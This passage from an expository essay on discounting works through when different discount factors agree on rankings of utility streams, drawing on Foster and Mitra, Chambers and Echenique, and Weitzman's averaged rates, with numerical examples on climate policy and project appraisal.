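This is a polynomial in δ. Unless the two streams give the same utility in every period, it has at most T roots, and the preference between them can change only at a root. A finite list contains finitely many pairs, so there are finitely many switching points between 0 and 1. All factors between one switching point and the next give the same ranking, as do all factors between the highest switching point and 1.

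Suppose the list is 1 unit of utility now (A), 2 units in period 10 (B) and 4 units in period 100 (C). This list has three switching points.

| δ | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| below 0.933 | A, B, C |
| 0.933 to 0.986 | B, A, C |
| 0.986 to 0.992 | B, C, A |
| above 0.992 | C, B, A |

Every factor from 0.993 to 0.9999 ranks the most distant payment first and the immediate one last. If the periods are years, Stern's rate also gives this ranking, while a constant 3 percent rate gives B, A, C. A strictly robust ranking can therefore be farsighted.

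The agreement depends on what is on the list. Each of these factors is below 1, so an agent using any of them would be strongly myopic if it had to rank all bounded streams, but the list contains no payment later than period 100. Moving the payment in C to period 109 makes an agent with a factor of 0.993 switch to B, while an agent with a factor of 0.9999 still prefers C.

For discount factors close enough to 1, the stream with the higher undiscounted total ranks higher, because the polynomial equals the difference between the totals at δ = 1. If the totals are equal, the stream whose utility arrives earlier on average ranks higher. For example, 3 units in period 2 rank above 2 units in period 1 and 1 unit in period 5, because the average unit arrives in period 2 in the first stream and about period 2.3 in the second. An impatient agent with a factor of 0.5 prefers the second stream, because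 it cares more about getting something in period 1.

A ranking can be the same at both ends of an interval of discount factors and still change in between. For example, a mine that its owner must clean up when it closes might lose 76 units of utility now, yield 175 next period and lose 100 in the period after that. Its net value is −76 + 175δ − 100δ², which is zero at δ = 0.8 and at δ = 0.95. Agents with factors of 0.75 and 0.99 both reject the project, but an agent with a factor of 0.9 accepts it. This cannot happen when only gains follow the initial loss, because the net value is then a polynomial in δ with at most one positive root.

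It matters both that the list is finite and that each stream is finite. If the list contains 1 unit now and 2 units after n periods for every n, the switching points are 2^(−1/n), which come arbitrarily close to 1, so every interval that reaches up to 1 contains some of them. Two infinite streams can also produce switching points arbitrarily close to 1. Suppose one stream is good in every period whose number has an odd number of digits, and the other in every period whose number has an even number of digits. As δ approaches 1, the run of periods that carries most of the weight moves from the hundreds to the thousands and onward, so the preference reverses infinitely often. Fixed policies in a finite decision process also produce infinite streams, but these are regular enough to avoid such reversals.

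### Single prizes at different dates

In bargaining, each side usually receives one payment, when the two sides agree. The pair (x, t) denotes a prize x in period t and nothing in any other period. *Time Preference* (Fishburn and Rubinstein, 1982) provides the standard foundation for discounting in this setting. The agent values (x, t) at δᵗu(x), where u is positive for every prize.

The uniqueness theorem fails here. For any other factor δ′ between 0 and 1, let k = log δ′/log δ. This number is positive, and δᵏ = δ′. Now replace u with the function v(x) = u(x)ᵏ. The value of a dated prize becomes

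δ′ᵗv(x) = (δᵗu(x))ᵏ.

Raising positive numbers to the same positive power does not change their order, so the ranking of dated prizes stays the same. Benoît and Ok give this construction, which they credit to Fishburn and Rubinstein, and conclude that the choice of discount factor is "entirely arbitrary" for such prizes. Ok and Masatlioglu (2003), in *A General Theory of Time Preferences*, write the model in logarithms as ln u(x) + t ln δ. Multiplying both terms by a positive number k changes the utility function and the discount factor but not the ranking.

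For example, a factor of 0.9 with u(x) = x gives the same ranking as a factor of 0.81 with u(x) = x².

| Prize | Value with δ = 0.9 and u(x) = x | Value with δ = 0.81 and u(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 now | 100 | 10,000 |
| 110 in period 1 | 99 | 9,801 |
| 130 in period 2 | 105.3 | 11,088 |

Each value in the last column is the square of the one beside it, so both columns give the same order. This agreement does not extend to options with two payments. Compare 1.5 units now with a stream of 1 unit now and 1 unit next period. With a factor of 0.9 and linear utility, the stream is better, at 1.9 against 1.5. With a factor of 0.81 and squared utility, the single payment is better, at 2.25 against 1.81. The order can change because a stream's value is a sum, and squaring each term before adding gives a different result from squaring the total.

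For dated prizes, the claim that u is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant is therefore incomplete. It holds if δ is fixed and prizes can arrive at any moment. If δ is free, one can also raise u to any positive power.

### Estimating a discount factor from choices

Many experiments on discounting use single dated prizes, so they face this ambiguity. Rubinstein (2003), in *"Economics and Psychology"?*, describes a common method in which the experimenter finds an amount y that a subject considers as good now as a larger amount x after t periods, then solves y = δᵗx for δ. This calculation assumes that utility is proportional to money.

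Suppose a subject has the utility function u(x) = √x and a discount factor of 0.9. She is indifferent between $81 now and $100 next year, because √81 = 0.9 × √100. An experimenter who assumes linear utility infers a factor of 0.81. More questions about single prizes will not reveal the mistake, since linear utility with a factor of 0.81 fits all her answers.

An experimenter can find the agent's discount factor by asking her about streams of payments. She is indifferent between $25 next year and $20.25 now. She is also indifferent between $100 next year and a combination of $20.25 now and $25 next year. An immediate $20.25 therefore makes up for losing the first $25 of next year's money, and also for losing the other $75. So the utility of $25 is halfway between the utilities of $0 and $100, and her utility is not linear. More questions of this kind determine the utility of other amounts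 to any precision. Once the experimenter knows that $81 has nine-tenths of the utility of $100, the agent's indifference between $81 now and $100 next year gives the correct discount factor of 0.9.

The uniqueness theorem assumes that the agent's ranking of all streams is known, but an observer usually knows much less. A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. Different reward functions can lead to the same behavior, even with the same discount function (Skalse and Abate, 2025, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*).

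Economists often avoid the ambiguity by making an assumption about utility. Benoît and Ok wrote in 2005 that, to their knowledge, every experiment that estimated personal discount rates had assumed that all subjects shared the same utility function for money. In *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, Chambers and Echenique (2026) value a dated prize at the amount of money multiplied by a discount weight. Fixing utility in this way also fixes the discount factor.

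Assuming that utility is proportional to money can distort the inferred discount factor. In the experiments that Rubinstein describes, the inferred factor was closer to 1 for larger sums. A constant factor can produce this pattern if utility is not proportional to money, so the pattern is not necessarily evidence against a constant factor. For example, with δ = 0.9 and u(x) = x + √x, the inferred factor is about 0.87 for a prize of $1 next period and about 0.90 for a prize of $10,000.

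Other choices are harder to reconcile with any constant factor. Rubinstein asked 222 students to choose between $467.00 in June 2004 and $607.07 a year later, and 55 percent chose to wait. He asked another 234 to choose between $467.00 on June 16, 2005 and $467.39 the next day, and 54 percent chose not to wait. If utility is linear, waiting a year for the larger sum implies an annual factor above 0.77, while refusing to wait a day for an extra 39 cents implies a factor below 0.74. Rubinstein proves that the conflict remains for any utility function under which each additional dollar adds no more utility than the one before. He attributes it to people ignoring a difference of 39 cents because the two amounts seem so similar. Each student answered only one question, so the experiment does not identify inconsistent individuals. But if the two groups were alike, at least 9 percent of students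 would have given the incompatible answers if asked both questions.

An agent that violates stationarity only slightly still has only one constant discount factor that fits it at all dates, provided that utility is fixed. Suppose that whenever two dated prizes are equally good, moving both forward so that the earlier one arrives now never requires changing the later prize by more than about 5 percent to keep them equally good. Chambers and Echenique prove that some constant factor then matches the agent's discount weights to within about 5 percent at every date, even if this condition holds for only one size of earlier prize. No other factor does, because the ratio between the weights of two different factors grows without limit as the delay gets longer.

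### When agreement requires neglect of the future

With dated prizes, agreement among all factors doesn't show whether the agent neglects the future. The earlier agent, with linear utility and a factor of 0.9, demands about 37,600 units in period 100 for giving up 1 unit now. We can also describe it as having a factor of 0.999 if we change its utility function to roughly x^0.0095. The higher factor makes the agent sound patient, but it still demands the same amount.

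The same is true if utility is bounded. With u(x) = x/(1 + x) and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent will not give up 1 unit now for any single prize in period 7 or later, because any prize that late, however large, is worth less than u(1) = 0.5. Describing the agent with a different discount factor does not change this cut-off, because a positive power of a bounded utility function is still bounded.

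Even for streams, where the discount factor is unique, the factor alone does not measure concern for the future. Benoît and Ok compare two people who each divide a fixed sum of wealth over time, one with linear utility and the other with u(x) = √x. If the first has a factor of 0.9 and the second a factor of 0.8, the first consumes everything immediately, since a unit is always worth more to her now than later. The second, despite her lower factor, consumes only 36 percent of her wealth now and about 23 percent next period, and spreads the rest over all later periods. Benoît and Ok call one person more delay averse than another if she prefers an earlier increase in consumption to a later one whenever the other does. They find that a more delay-averse person must have a lower discount factor, but that a lower factor is not enough to make someone more delay averse.

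Strict robustness therefore forces myopia only in special cases. The clearest is streams of good and bad periods, where different discount factors give the same ranking only if they are below 1/2. An agent that requires two factors to agree must rank these streams by the first period in which they differ. An agent with a single factor below 1/2 ranks them the same way without this requirement. The requirement rules out every more patient ranking of these streams, because each of those comes from exactly one factor.

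## What all discount factors in an interval agree on

If period utility can take every value in an interval, agents with different discount factors disagree about some pairs of streams but agree about many others. The unanimity preference ranks the pairs on which every discount factor in the set D agrees and leaves the rest unranked.

One project can be worth more than another at every positive discount rate without this being obvious from their cash flows. Foster and Mitra (2003), in *Ranking Investment Projects*, compare a project that costs $10 million and returns $5 million after one year and $8 million after two with another that costs $12 million and returns $10 million after one year and $3 million after two. The first costs less and pays more in the second year, but the other pays twice as much after one year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the first is worth about $2 million and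 the other about $250,000. The first is also worth more at every other positive rate, because subtracting the other's cash flows from its own leaves (2, −5, 5), in millions of dollars. At the discount factor δ, this difference is worth 2 − 5δ + 5δ², which never falls below 0.75.

From here on, the entries in a stream are amounts of utility, so the same subtraction works for any pair of streams. All agents with discount factors in D prefer x to y exactly when x − y has a positive value at every factor in D.

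### Building the agreed comparisons

Let D contain every discount factor from 0 to 1. At δ = 1 the sum of an infinite stream may diverge, so for this case Chambers and Echenique consider only streams whose entries' absolute values have a finite sum.

All the agents like to get a unit of utility now, and none of them would rather get it one period later. So gaining a unit now and losing it next period, (1, −1), has value 1 − δ, which is never negative.

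The next step applies the same reasoning to (1, −1) itself. If it is never bad, then having it now is at least as good as having it one period later, when it becomes (0, 1, −1). Subtracting the later version from the earlier one leaves (1, −2, 1), which is worth

1 − 2δ + δ² = (1 − δ)².

All the agents therefore like 1 unit now and 1 unit in period 2 at least as much as 2 units in period 1. Bringing one of the two units forward gains 1 − δ, while delaying the other loses only δ(1 − δ), because each further period of delay removes less value. *The Pareto Comparisons of a Group of Exponential Discounters* (2020), which grew out of the same work, compares this kind of agreement to the way all risk-averse people prefer the less spread-out of two gambles with the same average payoff. Agents with a constant discount factor, however, prefer payoffs that are more spread out in time.

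Repeating the step gives (1, −3, 3, −1), worth (1 − δ)³, then (1, −4, 6, −4, 1), worth (1 − δ)⁴, and so on. Delaying any of these patterns by s periods multiplies its value by δˢ. The resulting patterns have values δˢ(1 − δ)ᵗ, which are never negative for δ from 0 to 1. So these patterns, and any sum of positive multiples of them, are acceptable to every agent with a discount factor in that range.

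Chambers and Echenique use the stream (1, 4, 2, −7, 6, −2) as an example. It is hard to judge by eye, but it consists of 4 units in period 1, a unit moved from period 3 to period 0, and two copies of (1, −3, 3, −1) that start in period 2. Its value is therefore

4δ + (1 − δ³) + 2δ²(1 − δ)³,

and no part of this is ever negative.

They prove that there are essentially no other agreements. A stream x is at least as good as y at every factor from 0 to 1 if and only if sums of positive multiples of the building blocks come arbitrarily close to x − y. To see why, suppose that no such sum comes close. By a standard separation theorem, there is then a list of weights, one for each period, under which every building block has a value of at least 0 but x − y has a negative value. Felix Hausdorff proved in 1921 that any such list is, up to scale, an average of the lists 1, δ, δ², … for various δ. If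 the average value of x − y is negative, its value must be negative for at least one δ, and someone with that discount factor prefers y.

The words "arbitrarily close" are necessary even for finite streams, contrary to a remark in Chambers and Echenique's working version. At discount factor δ, the stream (1, −4, 4) is worth (1 − 2δ)², which is never negative but is zero at δ = 1/2. Every building block has a positive value at 1/2, so no finite sum of positive multiples of building blocks can equal this stream.

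### Testing a given pair

The theorem describes all the agreements but does not provide a procedure for deciding whether the discount factors agree on a particular pair of streams. Foster and Mitra provide one for finite streams and all factors strictly between 0 and 1.

Two conditions are easy to check and rule out many pairs. The first entry of x − y must not be negative, since an agent with a factor near 0 gives little weight to later entries. The sum of all entries of x − y must not be negative either, since an agent with a factor near 1 weights them almost equally.

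A simple test that guarantees agreement uses running totals. If D₀, D₁, …, Dₙ are the running totals of the entries of x − y, its value is

D₀(1 − δ) + D₁(δ − δ²) + … + Dₙ₋₁(δⁿ⁻¹ − δⁿ) + Dₙδⁿ.

Each running total has a positive weight, so x is better at every factor if no running total is negative and at least one is positive. For example, Foster and Mitra compare (−2, 2, 3, 4, 3) with (−6, 3, 4, 6, 2). The second stream is better in periods 1, 2 and 3, but the running totals of the difference are 4, 3, 2, 0 and 1, so the first stream is better at every factor.

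The test is stricter than necessary. The two projects at the start of this section have running totals of 2, −3 and 2, so they fail it even though everyone agrees about them. Foster and Mitra's sharper test, based on work by the mathematician Sergei Bernstein, writes the value of a stream with entries up to period n as a sum of terms δᵏ(1 − δ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, each multiplied by a coefficient. For three entries d₀, d₁ and d₂, the coefficients are d₀, 2d₀ + d₁ and d₀ + d₁ + d₂. If no coefficient is negative and at least one is positive, everyone agrees.

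For (2, −5, 5) the multiples are 2, −1 and 2, so this attempt fails as well. But one can treat the stream as having a further period in which nothing happens. The new list keeps the first and last numbers of the old one and puts the sums of neighboring numbers between them, which gives 2, 1, 1 and 2. None of these is negative, and indeed

2 − 5δ + 5δ² = 2(1 − δ)³ + δ(1 − δ)² + δ²(1 − δ) + 2δ³.

Foster and Mitra prove that x is strictly better than y at every factor between 0 and 1 exactly when finitely many steps of this kind produce a list with no negative numbers and at least one positive one. This can take many steps. The value of the stream (1, −6, 10, 1) is always above 0.12, but it takes 16 steps to show that it is positive. If there is a tie inside the interval, as with (1, −4, 4), no number of steps is enough. They suggest that in practice one can plot the value of the difference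 against δ.

The running-total test is exact when the discount factor may change from one period to the next. Foster and Mitra show that x is then better for every sequence of factors only if it passes the test. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Comparative Patience*, proves a similar result for any weights that never increase with time, and includes infinite streams. Allowing the factor to vary removes some agreements. The stream (1, −2, 1) has running totals of 1, −1 and 0, so it fails the test, and someone who weights the three periods at 1, 0.9 and 0.1 rejects it because it is worth −0.7 to her. Everyone's liking for a spread in timing therefore depends on each person having a constant discount factor.

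### Narrower intervals

Few people would insist on agreement across every factor from 0 to 1. For an interval from a to b, Chambers and Echenique replace the two basic patterns with (−a, 1) and (b, −1). Everyone whose discount factor δ is in the interval accepts losing a units now to gain 1 unit next period, which is worth δ − a, and accepts gaining b units now to lose 1 unit next period, which is worth b − δ. The new building blocks have values (δ − a)ˢ(b − δ)ᵗ and play the same role as before.

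Discount factors in a narrower interval agree on more, and some of these agreements are quite different. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.95, the block with s = t = 1 is (−0.855, 1.85, −1). Every agent with a factor between these values would give up 0.855 units now and 1 unit in period 2 to get 1.85 units in period 1. An agent with a factor of 0.5 would refuse because of the immediate loss, and one with a factor of 0.999 would refuse because the losses add up to slightly more than the gain.

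To test a narrower interval of discount factors, from a to b, Foster and Mitra rescale it to run from 0 to 1. They substitute a + (b − a)y for δ and apply their original test to the resulting polynomial in y. In their example, the larger of two projects requires an extra outlay of 4 and brings in an extra 5 a year later. The difference in present value, −4 + 5δ, is positive only if δ is above 0.8. People therefore don't agree across all discount rates, but everyone whose rate is at least 1 percent and below 25 percent prefers the larger project.

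### What each end of the interval controls

Suppose a project has only losses up to some date and only gains after it. Relative to the weight on that date, a higher discount factor gives less weight to each earlier loss and more weight to each later gain. So if the project is worthwhile at the lowest factor in D, it is worthwhile at every factor in D. The most impatient member of the group therefore determines which early losses everyone will accept for later gains.

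For projects with gains first and losses later, the most patient member has this role. Such a project is acceptable to everyone only if someone with the highest discount factor in D accepts it. Foster and Mitra mention Amartya Sen's example of the pesticide DDT, which raises crop yields at first and causes pollution later.

The range from 1 to 7 percent that the US Office of Management and Budget recommends shows how far apart these limits can be. We treat the rates as discount rates on utility and assume the gain or loss comes in a single later year.

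| Years of delay | Later benefit needed to justify a cost of 1 now | Largest later harm that a gain of 1 now can justify |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.97 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 29.5 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 868 | 2.70 |
| 200 | about 753,000 | 7.32 |

The middle column comes from the 7 percent rate and the last column from the 1 percent rate. Everyone prefers 1 unit now to 2 units in a century, but prefers 900 units in a century to 1 unit now. If the later amount is between about 2.7 and 868 units, the two options are unranked. The ratio between these limits grows by about 6 percent with each year of delay, so people disagree much more about the distant future than about the next decade.

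Whether robustness makes an agent less concerned about the future depends on which agent it is compared with. An agent that uses only the 7 percent rate demands 868 units in a century for giving up 1 now, just as the unanimity agent does. But the unanimity agent is much more reluctant to cause later harm, because it must also satisfy the lower rates. The 7 percent agent will cause a harm of up to 868 units in a century for a gain of 1 now, whereas the unanimity agent ranks the gain higher only if the harm is below 2.7. Compared with an agent that uses only the 1 percent rate, the unanimity agent is equally cautious about later harm but much less willing to invest in later benefits.

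The same holds for a planner who wants to satisfy both Stern and Nordhaus. With constant rates of 0.1 and 3 percent, the planner requires a benefit of about 19.2 units in a century for each unit of cost now, the same as under Nordhaus's rate alone. Stern's rate matters only for projects that impose later costs, where it reduces the acceptable harm in a century from about 19.2 units to 1.1 for each unit of benefit now.

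Checking only the two ends of an interval can be misleading when gains and losses alternate. The mine with a cleanup cost, for example, is worthwhile at a factor of 0.9 but not at 0.75 or 0.99. Not mining therefore ranks above mining if D contains only 0.75 and 0.99, but the two options are unranked if D is the whole interval between them.

### An interval that reaches down to zero

As the lowest factor in D falls, the agent requires larger benefits to justify a present loss. If D contains factors arbitrarily close to 0, no benefit is large enough. For a sufficiently low factor, the first period in which two streams differ outweighs everything later, so x can rank above y only if x is better in that period. For example, losing 0.01 units now to gain a million units next period is worthwhile for any factor above one hundred-millionth. But D contains lower factors than that, so the agent does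 not rank the trade above keeping the 0.01 units.

A stream cannot rank above another if it is worse in the first period where they differ, but being better in that period is not enough to rank it higher. For example, a stream that gains 1 unit now and loses 2 next period is better than nothing in the first period, but anyone with a discount factor above 1/2 rejects it. If D contains factors both above and below 1/2, neither option ranks above the other. A lexicographic ranking would prefer the stream because of the gain now.

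This veto is a serious obstacle to agreement about climate policy, because cutting emissions costs something now and brings most of its benefits later. In *Spaces for Agreement*, Dietz and Matei (2016) look for policies that people would choose despite different attitudes to time and risk. One prospect has what they call first-order time-stochastic dominance over another if its expected discounted utility is at least as high for every discount function that decreases with time and every utility function for which more is never worse. These discount functions include constant and hyperbolic discounting.

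Their test resembles the running-total test. It adds up over time the probability that a prospect yields a given payoff or less at each moment. To dominate, a prospect must never have the higher total, for any payoff level and stopping date, and must have a strictly lower total for at least one combination of the two. Other versions can rank more prospects by assuming risk aversion or impatience that falls with time. None of these tests can establish dominance if the better prospect violates the condition early on among its worst outcomes, however good its later results are.

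Dietz and Matei applied the test to emissions policies, using a version of Nordhaus's DICE model that includes uncertainty, and found that exact dominance failed. They then relaxed the requirement to "almost" dominance, which excludes "extreme" combinations of preferences. To determine which preferences must be excluded to restore agreement, they measured how large the violations were relative to the total difference between two prospects. From this they concluded that only people with extreme preferences about time and risk would oppose large cuts in emissions.

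The strength of this conclusion depends on who counts as extreme, which Dietz and Matei acknowledge is subjective. Their main restriction limits how much faster the discount function, multiplied by the slope of the utility function, may fall at one point than at another. If the violations make up 1 percent of the total difference, the fastest fall can be at most 99 times the slowest. With linear utility and a horizon of 200 years, this excludes every constant discount rate above about 2.3 percent, including 3 percent. Over a long enough horizon, it excludes any constant positive rate. The result could guarantee the agreement of someone who discounts at Nordhaus's initial rate only if the restriction were much looser and the violations correspondingly smaller.

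One can also introduce risk while keeping the discount factor constant. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026) requires agreement at every discount factor and every degree of sensitivity to risk, which reduces to ordinary unanimity if nothing is uncertain.

### Whether the preference is weakly myopic

The lowest factor determines how much the agent will sacrifice for the future, but it is the highest factor that matters for the formal definition of myopia. Suppose that D is a closed interval from a to b, with b below 1, and that the agent strictly prefers x to y only if x is strictly better at every factor in D. The gap between their discounted utilities varies continuously with δ, so it has a smallest value ε on the interval, and ε is positive. Now improve y from period n onward. By the tail bound for a single factor, the improvement adds at most

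Mbⁿ/(1 − b)

at any factor in D, where M again limits the change in any one period. Once n is large enough for this to be less than ε, x is still better at every factor. The preference is therefore weakly myopic, and also strongly myopic, since the improvement need not be constant.

With rates from 1 to 7 percent, consider 1 unit now and a permanent income of 1 unit a year.

- If the income starts in year 40 or earlier, everyone prefers the income.
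- If it starts between years 41 and 463, the two are unranked.
- If it starts in year 464 or later, everyone prefers the unit now.

An agent that used only the 7 percent rate would prefer the unit now if the income started in year 41. If the agent also used the lower rates, the income would have to start more than four centuries later for the agent to dismiss it.

The result also holds when the lower end of the interval is at or near 0. If D contains every positive factor up to b, the gap in value between x and y may shrink to zero as δ does, but the value of a late improvement shrinks even faster. If we divide both by the weight on the first period in which x and y differ, the gap has a positive minimum, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

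The result depends on what counts as a strict preference. Chambers and Echenique rank x at least as high as y if its discounted utility is at least as high at every factor. On the usual definition, x is strictly preferred if it ranks at least as high as y but y does not rank at least as high as x. This allows a tie at some factors as long as x is better at others. Take x = (b, 0, 0, …) and y = (0, 1, 0, …), where b is again the highest factor in D. At a factor δ, x is worth b − δ more than y, which is positive everywhere except at b, where it is zero, so the agent strictly prefers x. But if y gains even 0.01 units in every period from the ten-thousandth onward, y has the higher discounted utility at b, and the agent no longer ranks x above it. The same happens however late the gain begins, so the preference is not weakly myopic.

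This failure occurs even though the preference satisfies a condition that sounds much like myopia. Chambers and Echenique identify the properties that make a preference a unanimity preference for some closed set of discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, and prove that this set is unique. One of these properties, continuity at infinity, requires a constant stream to be at least as good as a stream x if, for every date, it is at least as good as x with everything after that date replaced by zeros. This condition prevents the infinitely remote future from having a weight of its own, but it does not protect a strict preference that rests on a tie.

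Another of their conditions, compensation, prevents the agent from ignoring the future. It requires that for any date there are low, middle and high levels of utility such that the agent would rather have the low level until that date and the high level forever after than the middle level throughout. A unanimity preference with a closed set of discount factors strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies this condition, because even at the lowest factor in the set, a large enough permanent improvement makes up for any finite wait.

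Weak myopia also fails if D contains factors arbitrarily close to 1, even if the agent requires a strict advantage at every factor. Let x be 1 unit now and let y be nothing, so that x is better at every factor in D. If y gains a positive constant c in every period from n onward, the gain is worth cδⁿ/(1 − δ), which grows without limit as δ approaches 1. The improved y is therefore better than x at some factor in D, however small c is and however late the gain begins. For example, suppose D contains the factors for every discount rate above zero and up to 7 percent. The agent then prefers a permanent income of 1 unit a year to 1 unit now if the income starts by year 40. If the income starts later, even in a million years, the two are unranked.

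Requiring robustness across discount factors very close to 1 therefore prevents myopia in the formal sense. But in this example, as in the one with a tie, a sufficiently late gain only removes the agent's preference for x and never makes it prefer y.

### Unranked options and defaults

The distant future matters to the unanimity agent. Suppose again that D covers rates from 1 to 7 percent, and that the agent can have 1 unit now or 100 units in a century. The unanimity agent does not prefer the unit now, although an agent that neglected the next century would. It also prefers 101 units in a century to 100 if nothing else differs, and it does not rank gaining 1 unit now above avoiding a harm of 3 units in a century.

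On the other hand, the options remain unranked even when the later benefit rises from 100 units to 800. This looks like neglect of the future if caring about the future means being prepared to give something up for it, but not if neglect means judging the distant benefit to be less important than the present one, because the agent makes no such judgment. The preference alone does not determine what the agent will do when it has to choose, so it cannot establish which description fits the agent's conduct.

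A common answer is to keep the default unless some alternative ranks above it. Chambers and Echenique note that the incomplete preference leads to a bias toward the status quo, a point they trace to Truman Bewley's work on choice under uncertainty. The consequences for the future then depend on the default. Suppose an industrial process yields 1 unit of benefit now and causes 100 units of harm in a century. A society with this discount set will not start the process if it is new, because at some rates, starting is no better than not starting. With the same preferences about the future, the society will go ahead if the process is already part of its plans, because at some rates, stopping is no better than continuing.

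Keeping the default has one advantage over choosing freely between unranked options. Suppose an agent expects 800 units in a century, exchanges them for 1 unit now, and then exchanges that unit for 100 units in a century. Each exchange is between unranked options, but the agent ends up with 100 units instead of 800, which is worse at every discount rate. An agent that leaves the default only for a higher-ranked option cannot lose this way, because each exchange increases discounted utility at every factor in D. But the rule does not help anyone decide what the default should be.

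Comparing two options with a third can sometimes help rank them. Foster and Mitra suggest that if project A is better than project B only at rates at which both are worse than doing nothing, there may be grounds for ranking B higher. But this does not help us choose between 1 unit now and 100 units in a century, since each is better than nothing at every rate.

An agent could also use a single factor in D to choose whenever the options are unranked. This would never overturn a unanimous comparison, whichever factor the agent used. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the agent would give up 1 unit now for anything above 2.7 units in a century, and at 7 percent it would require more than 868. The unanimity preference is compatible with both policies, so an agent that must always choose needs a further rule, such as averaging the factors or considering the worst case.

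## Averaging the discount factors or taking the worst case

An agent that must always choose between streams, such as 1 unit now and 100 units in a century, needs a rule that ranks every pair. Suppose it considers only two discount rates, 1 and 7 percent. If it averages discounted utility over the two rates, it prefers the 100 units. If it rescales the valuations so that a constant stream has the same value at both rates, and then counts only the lower valuation of each option, it prefers the unit now. Neither rule reverses a ranking that holds at both rates, so unanimity gives no reason to choose one rule over the other.

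### Averaging

To average, the agent gives each discount factor a probability weight, computes the discounted utility of a stream at each factor, and takes the mean. It makes no difference whether one averages over factors first or adds up over periods first, so the result is again a weighted sum,

w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

in which the weight wₜ on period t is the mean of δᵗ.

Chambers and Echenique show which properties single out the averaging rule, for streams whose entries have a finite sum in absolute value. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must not rank all streams equally. It must respect unanimity, meaning that x ranks at least as high as y if its discounted utility is at least as high at every factor from 0 to 1. Adding the same stream to both x and y must never change their order. Any ranking with these properties is an average for some choice of probability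 weights, and every average has them. Because of the last property, the agent must use a fixed weight for each period, whatever happens in the others. Unanimity then means that patterns such as (1, −1) and (1, −2, 1) cannot have negative values, and by Hausdorff's theorem the only weights that meet that condition are averages of the lists 1, δ, δ², …

The theorem does not determine the probability weights, which Weitzman took from his survey of economists. Using the average economist's rate gives a badly wrong answer for distant dates. The table gives equal weight to rates of 1 and 7 percent, whose mean is 4 percent. The effective rate at each date is the constant rate that would produce the same average discount factor.

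| Year | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Effective rate | Weight at a constant 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5% | 0.676 |
| 50 | 0.608 | 0.034 | 0.321 | 2.3% | 0.141 |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% | 0.020 |
| 200 | 0.137 | 0.000001 | 0.068 | 1.4% | 0.0004 |

At year 100, the average weight is more than nine times the weight at a constant 4 percent. By then the 7 percent rate contributes almost nothing to the average, so the result is close to half the weight at 1 percent. The effective rate spreads that one halving over more and more years as time goes on, so it falls toward 1 percent. The same thing happens with any positive probability on the lowest rate, although a small probability takes longer. With a 1 percent probability on the 1 percent rate and the rest on 7 percent, the effective rate is still 5.5 percent at year 100 and falls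 below 2 percent only after more than four centuries.

Averaging the discount factors over several rates always gives later periods more weight than discounting at the average rate does, because the factor (1 + r)⁻ᵗ is a convex function of r.

Weitzman smoothed the survey answers with a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail that allows only positive rates. If value shrinks continuously at rate r, so that the weight at time t is e⁻ʳᵗ, and the rates follow a gamma distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the average weight is

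(1 + ts²/m)^(−m²/s²),

which shrinks at the rate m/(1 + ts²/m) at time t. With the survey's mean of 3.96 percent and standard deviation of 2.94, this rate starts at the mean and is about 1.9 percent after 50 years, 1.2 percent after 100 and 0.7 percent after 200. It goes on falling toward zero, because the curve includes rates arbitrarily close to zero.

*Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) reports that the UK and France have adopted discount rates that decline over time, and discusses whether the United States should follow. *Gamma discounters are short-termist* (Gollier, 2014) argues against Weitzman's rule for uncertain interest rates, on the grounds that it does not generally follow from any social preference based on expected discounted utility. This objection is about discounting money, whose value to people depends on how rich they will be. A planner who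 averages discount factors on utility has a well-defined preference, but cannot simply take the probability weights from a survey about interest rates.

### When an averaging agent is myopic

If the average weights have a finite sum, the agent is weakly myopic, by the same argument as for a single factor. An improvement from period n onward adds at most M(wₙ + wₙ₊₁ + …), where M is an upper bound on the change in any one period, and this amount shrinks to zero as n grows because the weights have a finite sum. *Decreasing Impatience* (Chambers, Echenique and Miller, 2021) describes a finite sum as placing no weight "at infinity".

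The weights sum to the average of 1/(1 − δ), which is finite whenever the highest factor in D is below 1, but the agent may still wait a very long time for a gain. Offered 1 unit now or a permanent income of 1 unit a year, an agent that averages the discounted values at 1 and 7 percent prefers the income if it starts by year 394. The cutoff is year 83 at a constant 4 percent and year 463 at a constant 1 percent.

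If D contains factors arbitrarily close to 1, the sum may be finite or infinite. It is finite for Weitzman's gamma distribution because the standard deviation of the economists' answers is smaller than their mean. It would be infinite if the standard deviation were at least as large as the mean. It is also infinite if every factor between 0 and 1 is equally likely, since the mean of δᵗ is then 1/(t + 1), and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. When the sum is infinite, a permanent gain has infinite value, however small it is and however late it starts, so the agent is not weakly myopic. If the agent gives a probability of 1 percent to a factor of exactly 1, no weight falls below 0.01, so a unit in any period, however remote, is worth at least 0.01 units now.

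These results depend on how the agent scales the valuations before averaging them, even if it gives each discount factor equal weight. A constant stream of 1 is worth 101 at a rate of 1 percent but only about 15.3 at 7 percent, so averaging the raw sums gives patient valuations more influence. The agent could first multiply each sum by 1 − δ, which gives a constant stream the same value at every discount factor. With rates of 1 and 7 percent, this is equivalent to averaging the raw sums with 87 percent probability on the 7 percent rate. The weight on year 100 relative to the present falls from 0.185 to about 0.050, although the effective rate still declines toward 1 percent. If every factor between 0 and 1 is equally likely, rescaling changes the weights to 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)), which add up to 1, and makes the agent weakly myopic.

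### The loss of stationarity

An agent with a declining effective rate violates stationarity. Suppose a project costs 1 unit and returns 1.02 units a year later. An agent that weights rates of 1 and 7 percent equally rejects the project today, because the effective rate over the first year is 3.9 percent. It accepts the project for year 100, because the averaged discount factors imply a rate of about 1.02 percent between years 100 and 101. If it gives the two rates equal weight again when year 100 arrives, it will cancel the project it had planned.

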